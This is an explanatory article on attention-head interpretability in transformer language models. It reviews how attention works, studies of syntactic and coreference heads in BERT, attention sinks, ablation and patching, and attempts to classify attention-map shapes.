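# Do individual attention heads in language models carry interpretable meaning?

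## What an attention head computes and why people read meaning into it

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The transformer's characteristic component is the attention head, which determines, for each word in a text, which other words the model draws information from. Models contain many heads. BERT-base, a Google model central to the early research, has 144, and the study of BERT's internals became known as BERTology. Some heads produce patterns that resemble grammar, such as a link from an object to its verb, and since 2019 researchers have disagreed about how much these patterns reveal.

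### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base) that encodes which token it is and where it appears in the text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the heads first move information between positions, working in parallel. A feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. One word can therefore influence the processing of another only through the heads, which is probably the best reason to study them. If a model uses the fact that "cat" is the object of "fed", one or more heads must have carried information between the two positions.

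Each part of a layer adds its output to the vector it works on rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. This makes heads in later layers harder to interpret. By the fifth layer, the vector at the position of "cat" also holds information from other tokens, so a head that reads from there may be picking up something other than the word "cat".

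### From scores to weights to output

At each position *i*, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query works roughly like a search term, the key like a label it can match, and the value like the content filed under that label. In BERT-base, each is 64 numbers long because the model divides its 768 dimensions among 12 heads.

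The attention weight from position *i* to position *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the query. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key match. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the weights at each position sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely progresses. The table of all the weights of one head on one input is its attention map.

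The head then uses the weights to mix the values, and an output matrix $W_O$ stretches the mixture back to the length of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

This example uses the position of "cat" in the sentence "She fed the cat". The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have two entries instead of 64.

| Token | Scaled score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
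| She | 1 | 0.11 | (2, 0) |
| fed | 3 | 0.83 | (1, 3) |
| the | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |
| cat | −1 | 0.02 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum is (1.05, 2.53), and most of it comes from "fed". The output matrix converts it to full length, and the model adds it to the residual stream at "cat". One sentence can't show whether this head links objects to their verbs, as anyone who saw only the weights would be inclined to say, or always attends two places back. Both kinds of head would produce the same row here, because "fed" is exactly two places to the left of "cat".

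A layer runs all its heads at once. In the original description, the model joins their mixtures end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so it makes sense to talk about a single head's contribution. But the heads are independent only within a layer. Later heads and feed-forward networks work on the sum, and what they do with one head's contribution can depend on the rest of that sum.

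### Where a head reads and what it writes

The two formulas correspond to two halves of a head. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the halves are completely separable, and illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention map, then run again with those maps held fixed. The second run computes only the value and output half of each head. In the simplified models they study, which have no feed-forward networks, this makes the output a linear function of the input tokens.

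An attention map shows only the attention weights, not the values they multiply. If the value at "fed" in the example were (0, 0) instead of (1, 3), the map would not change, and "fed" would still receive 0.83 of the attention. But "fed" would contribute nothing to the weighted sum, which would fall to (0.22, 0.04).

A partial remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at the position it points to. Elhage and colleagues draw their maps this way because heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches, and the value vectors there are small. Such a map shows how much information a head moves from each position, but not what that information is about. Of two heads with identical maps, one could copy the verb's tense and the other its topic. Telling them apart requires looking at the value and output matrices or at the heads' effects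 on later layers.

### BERT-base and GPT-style models

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads each and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads each. Researchers usually refer to a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so head 8-10 is the tenth head of the eighth layer.

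The model was trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. For the main task, the training program picked 15% of the tokens at random and replaced most of them with a placeholder, and the model had to recover the originals from the words on both sides. In a second task, the model received two stretches of text and had to classify the second as the true continuation of the first or a random substitute. Nobody labeled subjects, objects or any other grammatical category, so any head that tracks them does so as a by-product of guessing words.

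Every BERT input contains two special tokens, CLS and SEP. CLS stands at the beginning, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole input for classification tasks. SEP marks the end of each stretch of text. Neither stands for a word, but heads can attend to both. Because the attention weights at a position must sum to 1, a head has to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. Several studies leave the special tokens out of their analysis. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of over 150 studies of the model, doubt that this is sound, because if attention to those tokens affects the model's output, an analysis of the links between ordinary words is incomplete.

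In every head of a GPT-style model, the family that includes today's chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. GPT-style models train by predicting the next token, and the task would be pointless if they could already see it. In "She fed the cat", a GPT-style head at "cat" can read from "fed", but a head at "fed" can't read from "cat", whereas BERT allows both. Otherwise the designs are similar. Devlin and colleagues chose the size of BERT-base to match OpenAI's first GPT, and GPT-2 small, which many later experiments use, also has 12 layers of 12 heads.

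### Why the maps looked like evidence

People were reading attention maps before the transformer existed. Earlier translation systems used a form of attention between the source sentence and its translation, and the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes how naturally this could be displayed as a grid showing which source words the system drew on for each translated word. A bilingual reader can quickly check such a grid, but there is no comparable check for a head inside a language model, because nobody knows in advance which word should attend to which.

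Vaswani and colleagues carried this practice over to the Transformer. They mention easier interpretation as a possible "side benefit" of attention, and their appendix shows attention maps from the fifth of six layers. In one, several heads connect "making" with the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads attend sharply from "its" to other words in the sentence, and the researchers suggest that these heads help to work out what the pronoun refers to. They also write that the heads "clearly learned to perform different tasks". They show only a few heads on a few sentences, and do not count how many heads behave this way.

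Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute the appeal of interpreting attention to the contrast with earlier networks, whose internal states were opaque lists of numbers. Attention weights explicitly link tokens, in a way that looks a little like how people read.

Attention maps also appealed to researchers because they can be read without further training. The usual way to find out what a network encodes is to train a second, smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict something like parts of speech from the network's vectors. But the probe also learns during training, and Rogers and colleagues note that the more complex it is, the less clear it is whether the knowledge comes from the original model. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) instead treated each head as a ready-made classifier. For a given word, it took the other word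 that received the most weight as the head's answer, then scored the answers against sentences annotated by linguists. It found heads that match particular grammatical relations this way. The paper called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. That describes the formula accurately, but it covers only the half of the head that determines which words it reads from. By 2020, Rogers and colleagues already listed the view as disputed.

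From a map it is a short step to a role claim, a statement such as "this head finds direct objects". Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, sort the common claims about BERT by what the head attends to:

- local heads attend to nearby tokens
- syntactic heads attend to grammatically related words
- delimiter heads attend to CLS and SEP
- block heads attend to tokens of the same sentence

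They also complain that the rules for assigning these labels vary from study to study. A head can therefore have a role in one study but not in another. One team called a head local if its highest weight fell on an adjacent token in at least 90% of cases, and syntactic if it beat a simple positional rule by 10%. Another team trained an image classifier on pictures of the attention maps.

### The objection, and the tools for testing it

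Sceptics object that only a few heads look meaningful and that papers show those few. BERT-base produces 144 attention maps for every sentence, and a printed figure has room for perhaps half a dozen. Rogers and colleagues wrote that visualisations of attention usually support only qualitative analysis, "often with cherry-picked examples", and that nobody should take them as definitive evidence. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about research on current architectures, where they find that studying single heads in isolation often amounts to "effectively cherry-picking learned modules without establishing their representativeness".

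The head shown in a figure may not behave the same way on other texts. Even if it does, it may not be typical of the model's other heads. A head could track direct objects without error and still be the only one of 144 that tracks anything. The claim about its role would then be true, but readers would be wrong to infer that heads generally have such roles. Choosing the best of many heads can also inflate the chosen head's apparent accuracy.

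Even a map that holds up on thousands of sentences is an observation, and it does not establish that the model uses what the head picks up. Kadem and Zheng distinguish plausibility, which means that an explanation fits human intuition, from faithfulness, which means that it describes what the model relies on. Researchers test faithfulness by intervening on the model.

Ablation, the simpler intervention, means switching off a component and measuring what changes. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiply each head's output by a mask that is normally 1 but is set to 0 for the head under test. Other researchers replace the head's output with its average over a set of texts, because zero has no special meaning inside a model and may produce states that never occur in normal operation.

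Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal outputs. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are in English and ask for a landmark's location, a shift suggests that the component carries information about which landmark it is. Ablation, by contrast, removes everything the component carried. Researchers use both methods to find circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identified computation.

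All of these tests apply to one trained model at a time. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and models with the same design and data but different seeds usually perform about equally well. There is no reason to expect head 8-10 in one model to match head 8-10 in another, because the outputs of a layer's heads are added together and their order is arbitrary. It is harder to tell whether the second model has a matching head anywhere. Bali and colleagues ask whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data would end up with the same heads, which can't be determined by testing a head's role in a single model.

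## Heads in BERT that track grammar

The strongest early evidence that single heads carry meaning comes from *What Does BERT Look At?*, which compared the 144 heads of BERT-base with sentences that linguists had already parsed. The comparison relies on dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of labeled links between pairs of words. Every word except one, the root, depends on exactly one other word, its parent. (Linguists usually call the parent the "head", an unlucky coincidence.) "She fed the black cat" has four such links:

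| Word | Parent | Relation | Where the parent stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | fed | subject | 1 to the right |
| the | cat | determiner | 2 to the right |
| black | cat | adjectival modifier | 1 to the right |
| cat | fed | direct object | 3 to the left |

The extra adjective distinguishes a head that links objects to their verbs from one that always attends two places back. At "cat", the first head still attends to "fed", but the second now attends to "the". Over thousands of sentences with varying distances, such differences add up to a measurable gap between the two heads.

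### Scoring a head against a fixed distance

The researchers ran BERT on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed newspaper text. BERT splits about 8% of the words into several tokens, so they converted each attention map from tokens to words by summing the attention to a word's tokens and averaging the attention from them. They ignored CLS and SEP, which they report makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction.

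The researchers scored every head in both directions. For direct objects, they tested whether the head attends from the object to the verb and whether it attends from the verb to the object. The published accuracy for a relation is therefore the best of 288 candidates, two for each head. In nearly all the highest-scoring cases, the dependent attends to its parent. They think this is because a word has only one parent but may have several dependents.

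A head's accuracy means little without knowing how easy the relation is to predict. In English, the parent of a determiner is very often the next word, and five BERT heads put more than half of their attention on the next word on average. Four others do the same with the previous word. The researchers therefore compared the best head for each relation with a positional baseline, which always picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best for that relation. For determiners, the baseline picks the next word and is correct 51.7% of the time. It would fail on "the black cat", where it picks "black" instead of "cat".

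### The results relation by relation

The published table covers 14 relations. The researchers included nine because they are common and added five because attention heads do well on them. The results below are sorted by margin over the baseline.

| Relation | Example (word → parent) | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Margin | Why listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | cat → fed | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 46.8 | common |
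| Determiner | the → cat | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 42.6 | common |
| Passive auxiliary | was → fed | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 | added |
| Object of a preposition | mat → on | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 41.7 | common |
| Clausal complement | slept → said | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 | 36.4 | added |
| Clause marker | because → slept | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 | 36.2 | added |
| Possessive | her → cat | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 32.8 | added |
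| Subject | she → fed | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 13.0 | common |
| Auxiliary | has → fed | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 9.6 | common |
| Adverb | quickly → ate | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 | 8.6 | common |
| Verb particle | up → gave | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 7.7 | added |
| Adjective | black → cat | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 7.3 | common |
| Preposition | on → sat | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 4.9 | common |
| Noun compound | cat → food | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 0.2 | common |

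The best head for each relation beats the baseline by more than 30 points on seven relations and by less than 10 on six. Without the five added rows, nine common relations remain, and the margin is above 30 points for only three of them and below 10 for five. The other is the subject, arguably the most important relation in an English sentence, and the best head finds the verb for only 58.5% of subjects.

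Accuracy alone can make a head look better than it is. The head for noun compounds is correct 70.4% of the time, but simply picking the next word is correct 70.2% of the time. The margin over the baseline can make a head look worse than it is when the baseline is already high. The particle head gains only 7.7 points, but the baseline left just 8.6 to gain, so the head removes about nine-tenths of the baseline's errors. The direct-object head removes a little under four-fifths of its baseline's errors.

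The table's evidence for grammatical heads comes from only nine of the 144 heads, or about 6%. Head 4-10 is the best head for four relations, heads 7-6 and 8-2 for two each, and six others for one each. The table lists only the best head for each relation, so the other 135 may also be informative. A head could be excellent at direct objects and still be left out because 8-10 is better.

The 80.5% score for possessives also depends on what counts as correct. In "the cat's tail", the treebank links "cat" to "tail", whereas head 7-6 links "'s" to "tail". The researchers counted the head's link as correct. They see the disagreement as a sign that BERT learned the pattern from text and did not copy a human scheme. That seems right, but accepting the head's link also meant fitting the scoring rule to the head.

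No single head parses whole sentences. Across all relations, the best head, 7-6, finds the correct parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. The researchers show attention maps for several of the successful heads and call the resemblance to grammar striking, but they note that "these are relations for which attention heads do particularly well on" and do not claim that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

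### Attention to SEP as a possible "no-op"

When the current word is not an object, head 8-10's attention still has to go somewhere, and most of it goes to SEP. Across layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to SEP, although that token appears only twice in a typical 128-token input and would receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

The researchers suggest that attending to SEP is a "no-op", a way for a head to do almost nothing when its function does not apply. If the vector at SEP instead collected information about the whole passage for other heads to read, heads at the SEP position should attend broadly over the text, but they put more than 90% of their attention on SEP itself and the other SEP. The researchers also computed how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes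 high, the effect of changing it becomes very small. This is decent evidence, although a gradient describes only small changes and can't be used to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to SEP at all.

Later work found the same behavior in GPT-style models, where the default target is usually the first token, called an attention sink. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement that almost 80% of attention in Meta's Llama-3 405B goes to the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares a head in Google's Gemma 7B to an if-else statement. The head becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token.

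*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) adds a mathematical argument. It considers a task in which a model must act only when a trigger token appears. The paper proves that any one-layer model with ordinary softmax attention that solves this task almost without error must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token, called a sink, at every other position. Replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 removes the need for a sink. The theorem covers a toy task, but it supports the intuition from BERT that heads need somewhere to put their attention when their function doesn't apply.

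If the no-op reading is right, attention maps from one kind of text can hide what a head does. One Llama 2-7B head discussed in the same paper has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. Someone who looked at it only on Wikipedia would conclude that it does nothing.

### Coreference, and all heads together

*What Does BERT Look At?* also tested the heads on coreference, which means identifying expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Ann" and "she" in "Ann fed the cat because she loved it". When an expression referred to something already mentioned, the test was whether its main word attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of that thing. In head 5-4, it did so 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other expression scores 27%, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and a rule-based system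 that also checks number, gender and person 69%. A neural system built for the task scored 83%, though on longer documents and with a different way of finding the expressions.

Head 5-4 does well even on descriptions such as "the company", reaching 58%, while matching main words reaches 40%. Word matching can't explain that gap, and the researchers suggest that the head links synonyms. This is perhaps more impressive than the determiner result, because the two expressions that refer to the same thing are often far apart, and picking a word at a fixed distance doesn't help.

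If different heads specialize in different relations, then the heads together should contain more grammar than any one of them. To measure this, the researchers trained a probe on all 144 attention maps while leaving BERT itself unchanged. The simpler version gives each head two learned numbers, one for each direction, and estimates the probability that word *i* is the parent of word *j* as

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\right)$$

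where $\alpha^{k}_{ij}$ is the attention from word *i* to word *j* in head *k*. It finds the correct parent for 61% of words, far more than the 34.5% of the best single head. A second version lets the importance of each head depend on the two words involved, which it represents with GloVe vectors, a standard set of word vectors from outside BERT. For "the" and "cat", for instance, it can learn to rely on the determiner head. This version reaches 77%.

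The researchers repeated the second experiment on a copy of BERT that keeps its trained word and position vectors but has random weights elsewhere. The score fell from 77% to 30%, so the probe needs trained attention to score well. A more demanding comparison is a small network that is given only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, which still reaches 58%. BERT's attention therefore adds 19 points to what the words and their distance can predict, which is substantial but much less than the 47-point gap between the trained and random versions. The result also comes from all 144 heads, combined by a classifier that learned from parsed sentences, so it doesn't support a claim about the role of any single head.

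### Replication on larger models

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) later repeated the test in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, using BERT-large and RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture trained for longer on more text. Both models have 384 heads. They used a different collection of parsed sentences and two ways of reading links from an attention map.

The first, called MAX, is essentially the earlier method and links each word to the word it attends to most. It treats every word separately, so the links may not form a tree. For example, "fed" might point to "cat" while "cat" points back to "fed". The second, MST (maximum spanning tree), starts from the correct root of the sentence and finds the set of links with the highest total attention in which every other word has exactly one parent and there are no loops. MAX can detect heads that specialize in one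 relation, while MST tests whether a head contains a complete parse. The team ignored the direction of links when scoring both methods.

With MAX, the best head in BERT-large finds 86.4% of object links, compared with 40.5% for the positional baseline. For adjective links, the figures are 84.0% and 78.7%. In a BERT-large with random weights, a control that the earlier single-head tests lacked, the best head finds 12.9% of object links and 11.1% of adjective links. Choosing the best of 384 heads can inflate a score, but that clearly doesn't explain the 86.4% on objects. The control is less useful for adjectives, where the positional baseline is the relevant comparison, because random weights wouldn't be expected to produce heads that attend to the next word.

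The trees that MST built from the best heads were only slightly more accurate than linking every word to its neighbor, even though MST was given the correct root and the simple rule was not. The team concluded that the models have heads that track particular grammatical relations but no head that tracks sentence structure as a whole, and that attention weights may reveal little of the grammar these models are known to have learned.

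RoBERTa partly supports that conclusion. It outperforms BERT on many language tasks, yet with MAX its best head finds 69.3% of object links, compared with 86.4% in BERT, and 74.4% of determiner links, compared with 96.3%. If easily readable heads were the main way these models handle grammar, we would expect the stronger model to have clearer ones. Even two versions of BERT-large, one of which distinguishes capital letters, differ by nine percentage points on object links.

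BERT's scores barely changed after further training on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Further training on logical inference between sentences raised the scores for links between clauses, from 48.1% to 63.0% for clauses that serve as subjects, and slightly lowered most others.

Neither study describes choosing its heads on one set of sentences and scoring them on another. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) did this for BERT-base in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, selecting heads on 1,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings and scoring them on a separate collection. The table shows the accuracy of the best head, with the positional baseline in brackets.

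| Relation | *What Does BERT Look At?* | Htut and colleagues | Limisiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.8 (40.0) | 86.4 (40.5) | 84.9 (39.2) |
| Determiner | 94.3 (51.7) | 96.3 (56.7) | 95.2 (56.5) |
| Adjective | 75.6 (68.3) | 84.0 (78.7) | 90.6 (78.3) |
| Subject | 58.5 (45.5) | 60.7 (40.4) | 62.7 (45.8) |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the annotation schemes and scoring rules differ, and Limisiewicz and colleagues adjusted the annotation in three ways to suit BERT, which matters mainly for subjects. But the object and determiner heads still perform well on new text, and performance on subjects is still weak. Ten annotated sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the baseline on most relations, so the choice of heads is also robust.

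Heads may track grammar better in English than in some other languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues also examined a multilingual BERT, averaging up to four heads per relation. Accuracy averaged 72.9% in German, against a baseline of 42.3%, and 68.0% in Turkish, against 60.0%. In Korean the heads did worse than the baseline, at 32.4% against 41.8%. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too little text in languages that put the verb last.

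### Syntactic attention during training

These scores don't establish that BERT needs its grammatical heads, and most research on the subject doesn't test this. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that only 19% intervened on the model. BERT alone accounted for 30% of all results.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, argue that intervening on a finished model would not settle the question either. A head might develop early in training and later stop being useful, yet remain so entangled with other components that removing it does damage. So they intervened during training instead, training new copies of BERT-base and tracking how well the best head for each relation found the correct parents. This score stayed low at first, then rose sharply between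 about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

Soon afterwards, grammatical ability improved abruptly. The team measured it with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model is correct if it assigns the higher probability to the acceptable sentence, and guessing scores 0.50.

To test whether the first development causes the second, the team added a term to the training loss:

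$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

The first term is BERT's usual loss for recovering hidden words. *D(i)* is the set of words that depend on word *i*, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. The results below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks.

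| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. The suppressed model still scores 0.67, keeping about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. It is also worse at its main task and on GLUE, so some of the drop in BLiMP may reflect a generally poorer model rather than a specific loss of grammar. The team acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it lost, and that the penalty may have affected something closely related to syntactic attention instead.

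Rewarding a model for more syntactic attention left its BLiMP score unchanged and made it considerably worse in other respects. Across 25 BERT models that differ only in their seed, there was also no correlation between how closely a model's attention follows grammar and how well it does on BLiMP. These models may vary too little for a correlation to appear, but the result weakens the case for using the accuracy of a model's heads to judge its command of grammar.

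Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, extended the work to GPT-style models. Syntactic attention emerges abruptly in these models too, and suppressing it in small two-layer models again lowered BLiMP scores. They also switched off heads one at a time in five models and measured how much this changed the match between the models' predictions and human reading times. Some correlations between this change and the heads' syntactic scores looked significant, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

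Whether syntactic heads form also depends on the amount of training text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models with 32 heads on between 1,000 and 60,000 passages. With few passages, the models memorized their data and no syntactic heads formed. Above a certain range of passage counts, the heads appeared abruptly, and those for the four most frequent grammatical relations emerged at about the same point. They also analyzed a simplified attention model mathematically and found that, with little data, its heads can differ from one another just by fitting chance features of the sample. Distinct attention patterns therefore don't prove that the heads have learned anything general.

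The training experiments change attention in all heads at once, so they can't confirm the role of a particular head such as 8-10. Two recent studies tested specific heads, with somewhat different results. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified three heads in Pythia 1B, a GPT-style model. This improved or maintained BLiMP scores on sentences such as "I know what the cat ate", where "what" belongs with the later verb "ate". The effect extended to kinds of sentences the researchers had not used in their analysis. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), by contrast, zeroed components one at a time in a model that carried out syntactic transformations, and found that several heads contributed to each transformation but none was indispensable. The feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention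 for 35%.

### Position, word class or grammar

A head that beats every fixed distance by 47 points must respond to something other than distance, but not necessarily to the grammatical relation between a verb and its object. It could link each noun to the nearest verb on its left, which requires registering only which words are nouns and verbs. In "She fed the small black cat", this rule correctly links "cat" to "fed". It would probably score well in general, because English objects usually come after their verb with no other verb in between. *What Does BERT Look At?* doesn't test this rule. The direct-object score also wouldn't show whether a head linked other nouns to verbs in the same way, because it counts only the words that annotators marked as direct objects.

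Head 4-10 is a good candidate for such a broader rule. Its four relations are noun compounds, adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries, and in each a subordinate word usually precedes the main word of its phrase. The rule "attend to the main word of the phrase, to the right" would cover all four. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a similar overlap in nearly all the languages they studied. Some of the heads they selected for adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners were the same, and these shared heads tended to find the main word of the phrase whatever its part of speech. The model may treat these relations as one, even though linguists name them separately.

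A head could also track something narrower than the relation it is named after. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, studied how well a probe recovers each relation from the vectors of five models, including BERT-base and GPT-2. The distance between the words and the variety of the parent words explained most of the variation between relations. Relations with more varied parents were harder to recover. The team conjecture that attention heads have the same difficulty, since a head would have to match one kind of dependent with parents whose vectors point in many directions. They did not test heads directly, but if they are right, a head's errors should cluster on unusual verbs, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

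*What Does BERT Look At?* investigates what BERT has learned, which is a more modest aim than explaining its predictions. The paper treats a head that tracks a grammatical relation as an important finding even if the model does not always use it. By that standard, the direct-object result is solid. Calling 8-10 "the direct-object head" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the head handles objects in particular and that BERT would process them less well without it. The accuracy score tests neither implication, since it depends only on where the head attends.

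## How many of BERT's heads look meaningful

The table of grammatical heads in *What Does BERT Look At?* lists nine of BERT-base's 144 heads and doesn't show what the other 135 do. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention maps from all the heads by shape, estimated how many could reflect anything linguistic, and then disabled heads to see whether accuracy fell.

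For most of this they used copies of BERT-base that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further on labeled examples of one task. They used seven GLUE tasks, including judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether two questions from Quora are duplicates (QQP), and whether one text follows from another (RTE).

### Five shapes of attention map

An image of an attention map is a square with one row and one column per token, where darker cells stand for larger weights. The team looked through many of these images and settled on five types.

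| Type | Appearance | What the tokens attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | One or more dark columns | Mainly CLS and SEP |
| Diagonal | A dark diagonal line | The previous or next token |
| Vertical + diagonal | Both of the above | A mix of the two |
| Block | Dark squares | Tokens of the same sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed structure | Varies with the input |

The heterogeneous type takes whatever the other four leave over, so every map fits somewhere. The team expected linguistic information mainly there. They attributed attention to neighboring tokens to BERT's original training and thought that attention to the special tokens helps the model to reason across two sentences. (One of their captions also counts block maps as potentially meaningful, which would raise the totals below.)

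They labeled about 400 maps by hand, 30% of them vertical, and trained an image classifier on the labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1, which combines how often its labels are right with how many true cases it catches. They then ran it on maps from up to 1,000 examples per task. The share of maps it classified as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP.

If every head always produced the same type of map, those shares would amount to 46 and 88 of the 144 heads. But the classifier labels individual maps, and a head may produce a heterogeneous map for one sentence and a vertical one for the next. The paper draws conclusions about heads from these labels without explaining how it treats heads that produce more than one type.

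### Why the share is only a rough bound

Kovaleva and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because an irregular map may reflect linguistic content but doesn't prove it. The map of a head that tracks objects changes from sentence to sentence because objects appear in different places, but the map of a head that scatters its attention haphazardly changes too. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, reused the 400 labels and described the heterogeneous share as a "crude upper bound".

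The figure may not be an upper bound, because some of the best-supported grammatical heads in BERT may fall outside the class that is supposed to contain them. For words other than the object, the direct-object head 8-10 attends mostly to SEP. In a sentence with one object, its map would therefore be a dark column with a single dark cell off to the side, and a classifier that uses only shape could well label that vertical. A head that links determiners to their nouns would often look diagonal, because the noun is usually the next word.

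The team ran into the second of these problems when they looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns. All the candidates had diagonal attention maps, so the team couldn't tell whether the heads linked words by grammar or by adjacency. A positional baseline would have helped.

They checked whether the vertical maps reflect anything linguistic. For every head, they added up the attention that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words received from the whole input. Almost all the high totals belonged to CLS and SEP. Fine-tuning made a few heads attend more to nouns and direct objects, or to negation, but those weights were negligible compared with the weights on the special tokens. This is good evidence against heads in which the whole sentence attends to one kind of word. It reveals little about a head like 8-10, because a verb that gets nearly all the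 attention of its object and none from the other words would still have a low total.

The classifier adds some error. The team report its score "on the annotated dataset" and mention no separate maps held back for testing. Prasanna and colleagues trained another classifier on the same labels, and it scored 0.81. They also labeled 600 maps in which each weight was multiplied by the length of the vector it applies to, and the score on these was 0.74. Attention to the special tokens shrank in the adjusted maps, so a head's type depends partly on whether the map shows raw or adjusted weights.

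### Two heads for semantic roles

Kovaleva and colleagues used FrameNet, a database of sentences annotated with semantic roles, to find out whether particular heads carry meaning. Words such as "sell" evoke the frame of a commercial transaction, whose roles include buyer, seller and goods. A role can stay the same when the grammar changes. Ann is the seller in both "Ann sold the cat" and "The cat was sold by Ann", although she is the subject of only the first.

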